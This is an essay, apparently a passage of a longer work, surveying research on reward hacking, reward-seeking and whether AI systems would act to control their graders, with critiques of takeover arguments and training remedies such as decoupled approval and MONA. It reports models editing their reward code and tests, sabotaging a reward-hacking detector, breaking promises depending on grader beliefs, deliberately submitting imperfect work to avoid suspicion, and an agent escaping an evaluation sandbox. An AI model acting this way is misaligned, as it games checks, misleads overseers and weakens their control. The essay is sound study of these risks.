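Three findings about language models are easy to confuse. Suppose a coding agent has to write a sorting program, which five tests will grade. If it writes a program that merely prints the five expected answers, it exploits a flawed grader. This is called *reward hacking*, and it may be only a habit. The agent is *reward-seeking* if it would have written a different program had it learned that the grader rewarded something else. It acts outside the task to control the grader if it rewrites the grading program so that every submission passes, and only this behaviour resembles the takeover scenarios.

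In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether mild forms of gaming lead to more serious ones. They trained a model on a series of tasks with exploitable rewards. In an early task it could score well by agreeing with a user's political views, and in later ones by altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. They then put it in a new situation where it could edit the code that calculated its reward.

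The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about one in 730. In seven of those 45, it also altered tests that might have exposed the change. A model trained only to be helpful never edited its reward in 100,000 attempts. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times.

This result is a problem for a simple reading of Turner's argument, because training had never rewarded the model for editing the reward code. But training had rewarded it for altering checklists, which is a similar act, so the model may have carried over a habit without any desire for reward. The behaviour was also rare, even though the researchers had built the whole series to encourage it.

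Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used more realistic training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training in which those cheats worked. One cheat made the test program stop early and report success.

The model learned to cheat, and around the same time it began to misbehave in situations unrelated to the tests. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool about 12 per cent of the time. The sabotage earned it no reward, but it weakened a form of oversight.

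When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. A desire for reward would not explain this difference, since cheating earned the same reward either way. The result fits Turner's view better, because what the training strengthened seems to have depended on how the model understood its own behaviour. Højmark and colleagues call this approach only a partial remedy and cite later work in which models still generalised badly.

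Cheating is now well documented outside such experiments. Højmark and colleagues cite a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a group that tests AI models. The model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests, and METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated the same way. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that current AIs routinely write test answers into their code, train on test data and play down problems to score well, though still somewhat incoherently.

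### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether models care about the grader by changing what the models believed about it and measuring how their behaviour changed. Cheating alone doesn't show that a model cares about the grader. Good behaviour is also ambiguous, because a reward-seeking model behaves as well as one that serves the user whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

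Telling a model in the prompt what the grader prefers would be unreliable, because the model might disbelieve it, or recognise a test and do what it thinks the testers want. In one transcript, OpenAI's gpt-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's and the user's preferences as a test and submitted code in the user's preferred style.

The researchers instead trained models on thousands of invented memos, articles and training manuals. They made two copies of the same model. One learned that OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer explicit loops. The other learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party rewarded or preferred, so they contained no example of an AI for the model to imitate.

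If R is the share of answers that use comprehensions, the measure is

R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions).

The result is positive if the model's style follows the grader's taste, negative if it follows the users' taste, and zero if its beliefs about the two don't affect its style. The conflict between the two tastes matters because a model that learns only the grader's taste may assume that users share it. The method failed for this reason in early trials with a single party.

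To check the method, the researchers trained models to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each model had been trained to please. It did worst with the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks, perhaps because the original model already did.

They then tested four snapshots of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a single reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law on coding style. Results changed comparatively little for conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which makes it less likely that later snapshots were simply better at absorbing the documents. The increase was clear in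 two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed in the other two.

Preferences about loops are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment to test honesty instead. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. In each version, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

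| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot broke its promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents, so the 87 per cent does not show that they made an honest model dishonest. Its behaviour changed more when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. It then kept its promise, even though OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. Its honesty seems to have depended on its belief about the grader, and could disappear if that belief changed. The late snapshot was also more sensitive to such beliefs than the early one in a second task, which gave it an incentive to falsify regulatory reports.

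The same method shows how reward hacking and reward-seeking are related. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to cheat by editing test files. In short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preference between loops and comprehensions was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the corresponding figures were 15 and 2. The documents never mentioned the cheats, so both models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit test files. But the large difference between the two models suggests that a model can learn to cheat habitually while still responding only weakly to its grader's preferences.

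According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Steering Claude Fable 5's internal activity away from its representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so that representation had been helping it score well. Unlike Turner's robot, which could learn its job without representing reward, at least some current models represent the process that scores them.

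It is uncertain how widely the o3 result applies, because it comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, and did not find the effect. This was a course project, and because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their own method extensively, they warn that a null result may only mean that the documents failed to change the model's beliefs. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning inevitably produces reward-seeking.

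Safety training may also make released models behave differently from the o3 snapshots. Schoen, a co-author of the o3 study, argues in an online discussion that Claude models behave better because of such training, and that an earlier Claude snapshot allowed to cheat in realistic environments would resemble the o3 snapshots. Even if Schoen is right, safety training may either remove reward-seeking or teach the model that graders reward good behaviour. In the second case, a model can look as honest as the late snapshot did, at 9 per cent.

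Even a strongly reward-seeking model might have little reason to take over. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting high reward on the current episode, or task. It distinguishes this from related motives that carry different risks. If an episode lasts an hour, such a model gains nothing from controlling its grader next year. The takeover argument depends on a long horizon, and the experiments with o3 don't show how far ahead the snapshots planned.

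### Acting to control the grader

Researchers have therefore found both cheating and reward-seeking in recent models, but much less evidence of models trying to control their graders. The closest experimental case is still Denison and colleagues' model, which edited its own reward when the researchers gave it access to the code. Some o3 snapshots opened the grading script or searched for information about the grader in up to a third of samples from tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. Reading the script can help a model cheat, but the grader still determines the score.

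Højmark and colleagues report that an early version of Claude Mythos went a little further. It gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was considering what an overseer would conclude as well as how to get a good score. It tried to deceive the people checking its work but did not stop them from checking.

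An agent can also act outside its task without involving the grader. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of a supposedly isolated cybersecurity evaluation and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had relaxed some of the models' usual restrictions to measure their hacking ability. The incident matters for the takeover argument's claims about capability, because it shows that an agent can cross boundaries its operators thought were secure. It is not evidence that the agent wanted to control its score, since it could have broken out simply because hacking was its task.

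Turner's prediction that an AI would protect its aims from further training now has some support too. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that this Chinese language model occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions might affect later training. It sometimes considers that a bad action could be reinforced and become more likely, much as Turner's robot avoids the button. In these examples, the model appeared to think the goals it was protecting matched its developers' intentions. A model with harmful goals could use the same reasoning to behave well only until training ended, so the tendency to protect its aims would not be a safeguard.

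In nearly all of this work, the grader is a program. A coding model that has learned to please its grader looks for a test file to find out what the grader wants, but a companion chatbot would have to look for clues in what its users say and do. Højmark and colleagues suggest that models trained on human feedback may be most aware of what is rewarded in conversation. Their method could test this by teaching one copy of a chatbot that its grader rewards long conversations while users prefer short ones, and teaching another copy the reverse. If the first copy then pleaded with users to stay and the second let them go, the developer would know that the pleas depended on what the chatbot believed about its reward.

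## Whether a capable AI would see that this is not what was meant, and what such stories can prove

To please a grader or a user, a model has to work out what they want. Several critics think such understanding rules out the confinement stories, because an AI clever enough to imprison people would also be clever enough to know that its designers never wanted that. Other critics find an AI that confines people conceivable but doubt that stories about it prove much.

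### The nanny with the dopamine drip

Richard Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues the first point in most detail. His title refers to a machine with the goal of maximising human pleasure that puts everyone on an intravenous drip. He also quotes a version from Yudkowsky and Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in which the AI rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Slightly simplified, his argument is:

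1. The AI in these stories is so intelligent that nobody can stop it.
2. It concludes that making people happy requires doing something to which they violently object.
3. People tell it that this conclusion is a mistake, and it carries on regardless. It must therefore treat its own conclusions as beyond correction, an assumption Loosemore calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.
4. So intelligent an AI would know that its reasoning can fail. Some of its concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors, and limited resources cut its searches short.
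5. It would therefore know that it is fallible while acting as if it were not, and no coherent intelligence could tolerate that contradiction.

Loosemore concludes that the stories are incoherent. He adds that an AI built this way would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe.

Loosemore thinks people believe the stories because they imagine an AI design in which explicit goal statements and a calculation of expected utility govern everything the AI does. He contrasts it with a "swarm relaxation intelligence", in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible, so a single badly worded goal would have much less influence. He says that no working system of the first kind has reached human-level intelligence, and he counts the roughly seven billion humans as working examples of the second.

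The third step is the weak one. People's protests reveal a mistake only if the AI's aim is to do what they meant. Suppose an AI is 95 per cent sure that the drip would bring it maximal reward. When its designers protest, it learns that they never intended the drip, but it learns nothing new about how much reward the drip would bring, so it stays 95 per cent sure. It can doubt every one of its beliefs and still have no reason to drop the plan. Loosemore insists that his objection concerns only logical consistency and doesn't assume that an AI shares human values. But an AI can want one thing and know that its designers wanted another without being inconsistent.

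His objection does work against stories like the one about the jars, in which the makers are supposed to have successfully given their machine "motivations of benevolence". A machine that really wanted what they meant by happiness would treat their horror as strong evidence that the jars were wrong. The Mink story doesn't depend on a misread instruction, because Mink's training rewards it for delighting users who keep paying.

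Loosemore also discusses a safeguard in which part of the AI's program could compare its plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky liked the idea, but warned that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore finds this odd, because an AI that has to check with the programmers before it acts would also have to check before rewiring them.

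The two men seem to have different safeguards in mind. Loosemore is right that a rule against acting without prior approval forbids the AI from rewiring someone, since rewiring is itself an action that needs approval. But if the AI instead earns one point for each approval, an honest proposal with a 30 per cent chance of approval is worth 0.3 points on average, while the same proposal put to rewired programmers is worth nearly 1. Rewards based on thumbs-up ratings or minutes of use work the same way.

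### Pinker's shorter version

Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), calls such scenarios "self-refuting". He says they require people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI, yet foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and an AI that can rewire brains but causes havoc through elementary misunderstandings. In his view, intelligence includes interpreting what a speaker intends and choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals.

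Pinker's point about testing is serious, and later critics have developed it. His point about misunderstanding conflicts with his own view, repeated in the same essay, that intelligence is separate from wanting something. If that view is right, an AI could understand its designers' intentions perfectly and have no wish to carry them out.

### Knowing an intention without being moved by it

Rob Bensinger, another MIRI writer, gave essentially this reply to an earlier version of Loosemore's argument. His slogan was that the genie knows but doesn't care. He argued that a superintelligent AI would understand what its designers meant, perhaps better than they did, but would act on the objective they had given it.

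In a passage quoted in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a 2023 essay by Matthew Barnett, Bensinger argues that if designers want an AI to adopt better goals once it is clever enough to understand them, they have to put that instruction in its code at the start. They would have to write it with their own imperfect grasp of what "better" means, and the AI would follow what they wrote. This also answers Loosemore's prediction that a badly designed AI would make itself safe, because the AI would judge any redesign by the goals it already had, much as Turner's rubbish robot judges pressing the button.

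MIRI's usual analogy is contraception. Natural selection made sex pleasurable because sex led to reproduction, yet people who learn this don't conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. The analogy shows that someone can understand the process that shaped them without adopting its "purpose", but it is weaker evidence that an AI will do the same. Kraus (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that no engineer supervised evolution, paused it to see how things were going, or introduced clever test cases.

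Better evidence comes from language models. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code or subverted a task's set-up to get impossibly high scores. The models showed that they knew users didn't want this and disavowed cheating when asked. METR concludes that the cause was not an inability to understand what users wanted.

This is a problem for Loosemore's argument, because language models are neural networks and resemble his swarm design much more than his logical one. They take an enormous amount of context into account and contain no line of code that states their goal, yet they still cheated. Their cheating doesn't show that they had a settled aim of getting reward, since a model may state a rule correctly when asked about it and still fail to apply it in the middle of a task, as people often do.

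### What language models change

Barnett thinks MIRI's writers should still revise their views. He separates two problems that the phrase about the genie tends to conflate. The first is specifying what people value in a form a machine could use as its objective, and the second is making an AI care about that objective. He argues that MIRI used to present both as hard, and that GPT-4 showed that the first is easier than expected.

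Barnett cites a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Barnett doesn't expect language models to fail like that. He says GPT-4 generally did what he intended, even when that differed from his literal words, and could judge whether an outcome was good about as well as an ordinary person, at least in text. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes. In a reply that Barnett quotes, Soares accepts that language models have had plenty of exposure to humanity, but says the hard part was always making an AI care.

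Barnett seems right about specification. If a developer described a caged user to a current chat model and asked whether the user was enjoying good company, the model would hardly need superhuman insight to answer no. It would reject jars, electrodes and paralysed grins by the same judgement, without needing a separate rule against each. The older picture of a machine that takes every word literally is therefore much less convincing than it was.

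But that judgement makes a difference only if the company uses it. Chai took its chatbot's training labels from whether users kept writing, and Meta's annotators chose the more engaging of two replies. A reward based only on engagement doesn't take into account a model's judgement that people shouldn't be caged.

Training a model to follow intentions also does not determine which aim it acquires, since helping users and getting high ratings mostly require the same behaviour. Both aims require an understanding of people, but a model that aims for high ratings can also use that understanding to predict which faults a rater will miss. The honesty of the late o3 snapshot depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, but it evidently understood what a promise was, whether or not it kept one.

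*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that the goal should be AI that follows instructions in safe ways, and that this tolerates more error than giving an AI perfect values to pursue on its own. On this view, the most important motivation is to reject rogue behaviour. An AI companion that misjudged how much company a lonely user needs would then do limited harm if it firmly refused to stop him from leaving, though instilling that refusal reliably is a separate problem.

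### What reviewers say about the method

Some critics object less to the imagined AI than to how the stories support their conclusions. Several reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that contains Mink, raised this objection.

Collier, who worries about superintelligence herself, complains in *More Was Possible* (2025) that the book spends whole chapters on the motives of future AIs and very little space on how those AIs would come to exist. It gives two sentences to the idea of a sudden jump from subhuman to superhuman ability, though she thinks its case for certain doom depends on such a jump. Yudkowsky denies that the case depends on it.

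Her more damaging charge is that the argument is "selectively permeable to evidence". The book says that AIs will have alien values because companies grow them through training instead of designing them. Yet Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to design them. If opposite facts lead to the same conclusion, the conclusion can't rest on those facts. Collier also notes that today's models learn from human writing and that their misbehaviour has been easy to understand. Chatbots flatter people because flattery increases engagement, which makes money. This evidence counts against alien motives but supports the simple version of Mink, which needs only the familiar motive of increasing engagement.

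Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects to the book's definition of intelligence as predicting the world and steering it. That definition makes every sufficiently intelligent system an agent that reshapes the world. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam without clearing it. The objection is a fair warning against deriving a motive from a definition. However, the review also claims that language models only predict, and that engineers use traditional methods to build the parts that set goals and plan. This is a poor description of current coding agents, which developers train by reinforcement learning to complete tasks.

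Kraus thinks the book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to give an AI the right aims, whether an AI with the wrong ones could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before a superhuman AI exists. He uses these questions to test the book's longest story. Its AI, Sable, can solve the Riemann hypothesis when it finishes training, yet its makers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. Intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects that an AI caused a plague that lasts for years.

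Kraus calls these assumptions unrealistic today and even less plausible in a future with AI as capable as Sable. Outside groups already test new models for misbehaviour, and the European Union and California have passed laws on AI. But testing doesn't guarantee containment. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its evaluation.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a superintelligence to use strategies that no human can anticipate, yet they spend three chapters on how Sable wins. They can reasonably reply that a beginner can predict that a chess program will beat him without predicting any of its moves, so a story can describe one possible path to an outcome that doesn't depend on that path. But the beginner already knows that the program plays to win and is much stronger than he is, which are the two points in dispute about a future AI.

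Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) suggests that stories of AI manipulating people reveal more about the people who tell them than about language models. That is a reason not to think a story likely just because it is vivid. It can't show that a particular story is false, since people may tell a true story for bad reasons.

### Whether ordinary testing would catch it

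In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop Pinker's point about testing. They imagine asking a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They argue that organisations give a system control over important decisions only after it has handled less important ones well, so an AI without common sense would never get the chance to turn the world into paperclips.

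They call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They recognise that an AI might behave well until it has power, but regard such deception as an engineering problem. Developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect it.

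Narayanan and Kapoor also say that reinforcement learning on a single objective over a long horizon, the design in the confinement stories, is notorious for going wrong. They expect agents built this way to be more ineffective than dangerous in the open-ended real world. That is a prediction about capability, and it may not hold as agents improve.

The argument about testing holds better for a clumsy AI than for a patient one. Suppose that, of 100 systems a company might build, 90 are safe, nine misbehave immediately, and one waits before misbehaving. If tests remove the nine, the share of unsafe systems falls from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. That is a large gain, but the unsafe system that remains is the kind Cotra describes. Testing also fails when the tests reward the fault they are meant to catch. For example, OpenAI first tried its flattering version of GPT-4o on a small share of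 users, and the signals from those users looked good.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. If companies hand important work to AI within months, people will have fewer low-stakes trials to learn from. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI people can safely test works under different conditions from one that could kill everyone. Kraus replies that they don't explain why the two sets of conditions should differ so sharply. If abilities grow gradually, people can learn something about each generation of AI by testing the one before.

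### Three claims inside one story

Defenders of the thought experiments can say that much of this criticism asks too much, because a story about a stated objective only has to show that the objective permits something terrible. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which makes a future more likely the better it scores on a function the user sets. The user wants to get his elderly mother out of a burning building. The device has a Regret Button, and any future in which he presses it scores terribly. As he reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills him before he can press it.

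An example with invented scores shows what has gone wrong. The function gives 1 point if the mother leaves the building and subtracts 100 if her son presses the button.

| Future | Score |
|---|---|
| She leaves unhurt and he has no regrets | 1 |
| She leaves badly burned and he presses the button | −99 |
| She leaves badly burned and he dies before he can press it | 1 |

The button is a form of feedback, and the flaw is in the function, which treats a dead feedback provider the same as a satisfied one. Loosemore's objection does not apply here, because the Pump is a mechanism with no understanding that could fail.

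In an online discussion of Loosemore's paper, one commenter defends the stories as "merely illustrative", arguing that designers could probably guard against any single disaster, but that there will be many and nobody can list them all in advance. If there were 100 independent loopholes and designers closed each with 95 per cent reliability, they would have only about a 0.6 per cent chance of closing them all. But the loopholes aren't independent if one good judge of outcomes can recognise most of them, as Barnett thinks language models can.

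The story of an AI that cages its users can seem to establish three separate claims:

- *Ranking*: the objective scores the bad outcome above the good one.
- *Training*: a real training process would produce an agent with that objective.
- *Power*: the agent would be able to bring the outcome about.

The story alone supports only the ranking claim, and a simple comparison would be enough to support that. A captive who talks all day adds far more to a count of minutes than a free user who talks for an hour. Captivity therefore ranks above freedom on that count, though simulated users may rank above both.

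That comparison doesn't help settle whether training makes an AI want what it is rewarded for, or whether an AI could gain the power to confine people. A developer who rewards minutes of conversation might get a chatbot that habitually asks questions, or one that cares about sounding friendly, and Turner objects that reward need not become an aim at all. An author can write that Mink builds cages, but a real system would have to get past guards, rival systems and an off switch.

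Confinement of this kind requires all three claims to be true, so its probability is the product of theirs, provided that each is estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Two people who are both certain of the ranking can therefore reach very different estimates. If one gives the claim about training a 20 per cent chance and the claim about power 10 per cent, the result is 2 per cent. If the other gives them 90 and 80 per cent, it is 72 per cent. Both can accept the story in full, and more stories about badly chosen rewards would not bring their estimates closer.

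The critics mostly dispute the claims about training and power. Loosemore denies that a coherent AI would pursue the literal objective, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would pass its early tests, and Kraus doubts that it could win. All of them could still accept that a literal measure of happiness might give full marks to people in jars. Yudkowsky and Soares offer separate arguments for the claims about training and power, such as the analogy with evolution and the speed at which machines could think, but those arguments have to succeed without support from the Mink story.

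A story that shows only that a reward ranks a bad outcome above a good one can still be useful to a developer. One example is enough to show that a reward is unsafe to maximise without limit, and the developer can find it before training anything. If confined users would score higher than free ones, the developer can change what the reward counts, whether or not the chatbot could ever confine anyone.

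## Training designs that remove the reason to influence people

A developer who finds that a reward ranks captivity above freedom can rewrite the reward, but the new one may have a flaw that nobody has spotted. Several researchers have therefore accepted an imperfect reward and changed how a system learns from it, so that the system gains nothing by influencing the people who supply the reward.

### Judging plans by today's reward

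In the grid world of rocks and diamonds, an ordinary agent flips the reward's settings because it will earn more under the new ones. Everitt and colleagues remove this gain with *current-reward-function optimisation*, an idea they trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. When an ordinary agent plans at step k, it adds up

R(S_t; Θ_t)

over the future steps t, where S_t is the state of the world and Θ_t the reward's settings at step t. The modified agent adds up R(S_t; Θ_k) instead, so it scores the whole future by today's settings. Suppose diamonds earn +1 and rocks −1 today, and the agent can reach two diamonds and five rocks. Switching rocks to +1 and then collecting them is worth 5 points by the future settings but −5 by today's, while collecting the diamonds is worth 2.

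Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested the idea in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, using a version of this world where a movable word determines whether rocks or diamonds earn reward. The user wants diamonds, but there are more rocks. A standard agent quickly learned to push the word and collect rocks. The modified agent left the word alone and collected diamonds, earning less reward than the standard agent but doing the intended task much better. It needed access to the rule behind its reward to plan this way, which is easy to provide when the rule is a word on a grid.

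An agent of this kind may still resist correction. If the settings start out wrong and the agent foresees how the user's correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids him and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe a variant that plans as if the current settings would govern everything it does later. This variant has no reason to avoid the user or touch the switches, and it ends up collecting diamonds. The design works only if the settings affect nothing except the reward. If other people could read the settings, for instance, an agent might change them to convince those people that it will cooperate.

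When the reward comes from human feedback, the settings are the user's standards, so a developer would have to model how the user judges things today and freeze that model. A chatbot would then gain nothing by lowering the user's standards. But the model's initial mistakes would remain, and the chatbot would keep serving wishes the user may outgrow, like Derek's wish to be a poet. The design also doesn't help when the reward is a count of minutes, because a user who becomes dependent stays longer and each extra minute still earns a point under today's rule.

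Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that treat ratings as evidence of what the user wants, rather than as the thing to maximise. If such an agent correctly models how ratings come about, it gains nothing from faking or forcing a rating. But it still gains from better information, and might forcefully interrogate the user to get it.

### Asking about an action the agent did not take

When a person rates what an agent has just done, the action may already have affected the rating. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by having the agent draw two actions independently from the same policy at each step. The agent carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, and training changes only the probability of the action it asked about.

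Suppose an agent can either help, which the supervisor rates 1, or tamper, which he rates 0 but which adds 10 to the next rating the agent receives. If he rates the action the agent took, helping earns 1 and tampering earns 10. Suppose instead that the agent tampers half the time, but asks him to rate an action chosen independently of the one it took. Tampering then adds an average of 5 points to the rating of either action, so helping averages 6 and tampering 5. Training favours helping, even though the supervisor never noticed the tampering.

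The researchers tested this in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built for studying tampering. The distance between two blocks stores the agent's feedback, so the agent can change its feedback by pushing a block. The blocks can stand for a person. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that makes its user dependent on addictive games because this makes his wishes easier to predict and satisfy.

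The agents had to collect apples, including a valuable one behind a locked door. The table shows how often they tampered and how much true reward they earned.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Q-learning, approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient, approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
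| Policy gradient, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that agents disturb the blocks by accident at a rate of about 6 per cent. Most of the improvement came from replacing reward with approval, which the agents maximised one step at a time. Agents trained on approval of their own actions tampered when they came across the blocks on the way to an apple, but did not seek them out. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering.

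Punishing tampering was far less effective. When the researchers subtracted reward whenever a detector suspected tampering, the agent learned to move each block a little at a time and still tampered in 84 per cent of episodes. The filters that Williams and colleagues tried on their chat model had a similar weakness.

The supervisor in these experiments was a network that had already learned the game with a secure reward. A human supervisor would have a harder task because he would have to judge actions without ever seeing their results. The agents also needed about 100 million steps of training. The mathematical guarantee assumes that tampering raises the ratings of all actions equally, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong an assumption for many real settings. Flattery might fit it if it puts a user in a good mood and he then rates everything higher. Persuading him that long conversations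 are good for him would not fit it, because that raises the ratings specifically of replies that prolong conversations.

### One step at a time, with a far-sighted rater

A short horizon removes the reward for slowly changing a user, but it also removes the reward for slowly helping him. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the benefit of foresight by getting it from a human. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent chooses each action to maximise

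immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help in the long run. Later rewards don't count towards the action's score. The agent can therefore learn long plans only if each step looks promising to the overseer, and it gains nothing by preparing a trick that will pay off later.

In the feed with two kinds of content, A earns 10 minutes on the first day and B earns 8. An overseer who foresees that B will make the man dependent can subtract points for it, and the system shows A. The overseer has to predict this result rather than copy it from the logs. If the company sets the approval term to the minutes that users actually spent over the next nine days, A scores 10 + 90 = 100 and B scores 8 + 156 = 164, so the system shows B and makes him dependent.

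Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same step-by-step rewards for both. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but higher on good tests it had not seen. The setting is somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

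In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost nothing to penalise. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as was possible without using that information.

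The third setting most closely resembles interference with a feedback provider. An agent on a grid earns a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees this happen. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera with one box so that they could score with both. The one-step agent pushed a single box into the hole, as intended, but its approval came from a nearly ideal source. As the researchers made approval less accurate, agents needed longer horizons to do the task well. Even with very noisy approval, though, some horizon let the agent perform well without blocking the camera.

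The problem also returned in the loan setting when approval was based on outcomes. The researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The new model soon learned to hint at nationality in a way the frozen copy detected.

MONA's main drawback is that an agent can't learn a good plan if its overseer doesn't see the plan's value. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move that baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have produced it. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, for which they consider closer monitoring sufficient. MONA also doesn't prevent flattery, which can earn reward in a single reply, and the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. Krueger and colleagues found that selection among short-sighted learners can bring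 back behaviour that favours long-term reward.

### Ignoring gains that come from changing the person

Some influences are acceptable and others aren't, even when they take equally long to work. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a method that lets the designer mark certain parts of the world, such as a user's preferences, as *delicate*. The training process then calculates the reward as if the delicate parts had developed as they would have by default, so an action earns credit only for its effects on everything else.

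In one example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and an ordinary agent barges him into a nearby river. If the designers label the person's position "delicate", the agent calculates its reward as if he were still on the path. Barging him aside then gains it nothing, so it takes the long path.

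The same calculation protects the man with the two-content feed. If the system must score every plan as if he remained a casual user, A yields 10 minutes a day and B yields 8, so A scores higher over any horizon. Unlike MONA, the method allows the system to plan far ahead, for instance to earn his loyalty with good recommendations.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. They marked users' interests as delicate and left users' loyalty to the service open to influence. Three versions of the method slowed the change in interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to the training time. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, which moves learners between groups of users, slowed the change at first but led to more change by the end.

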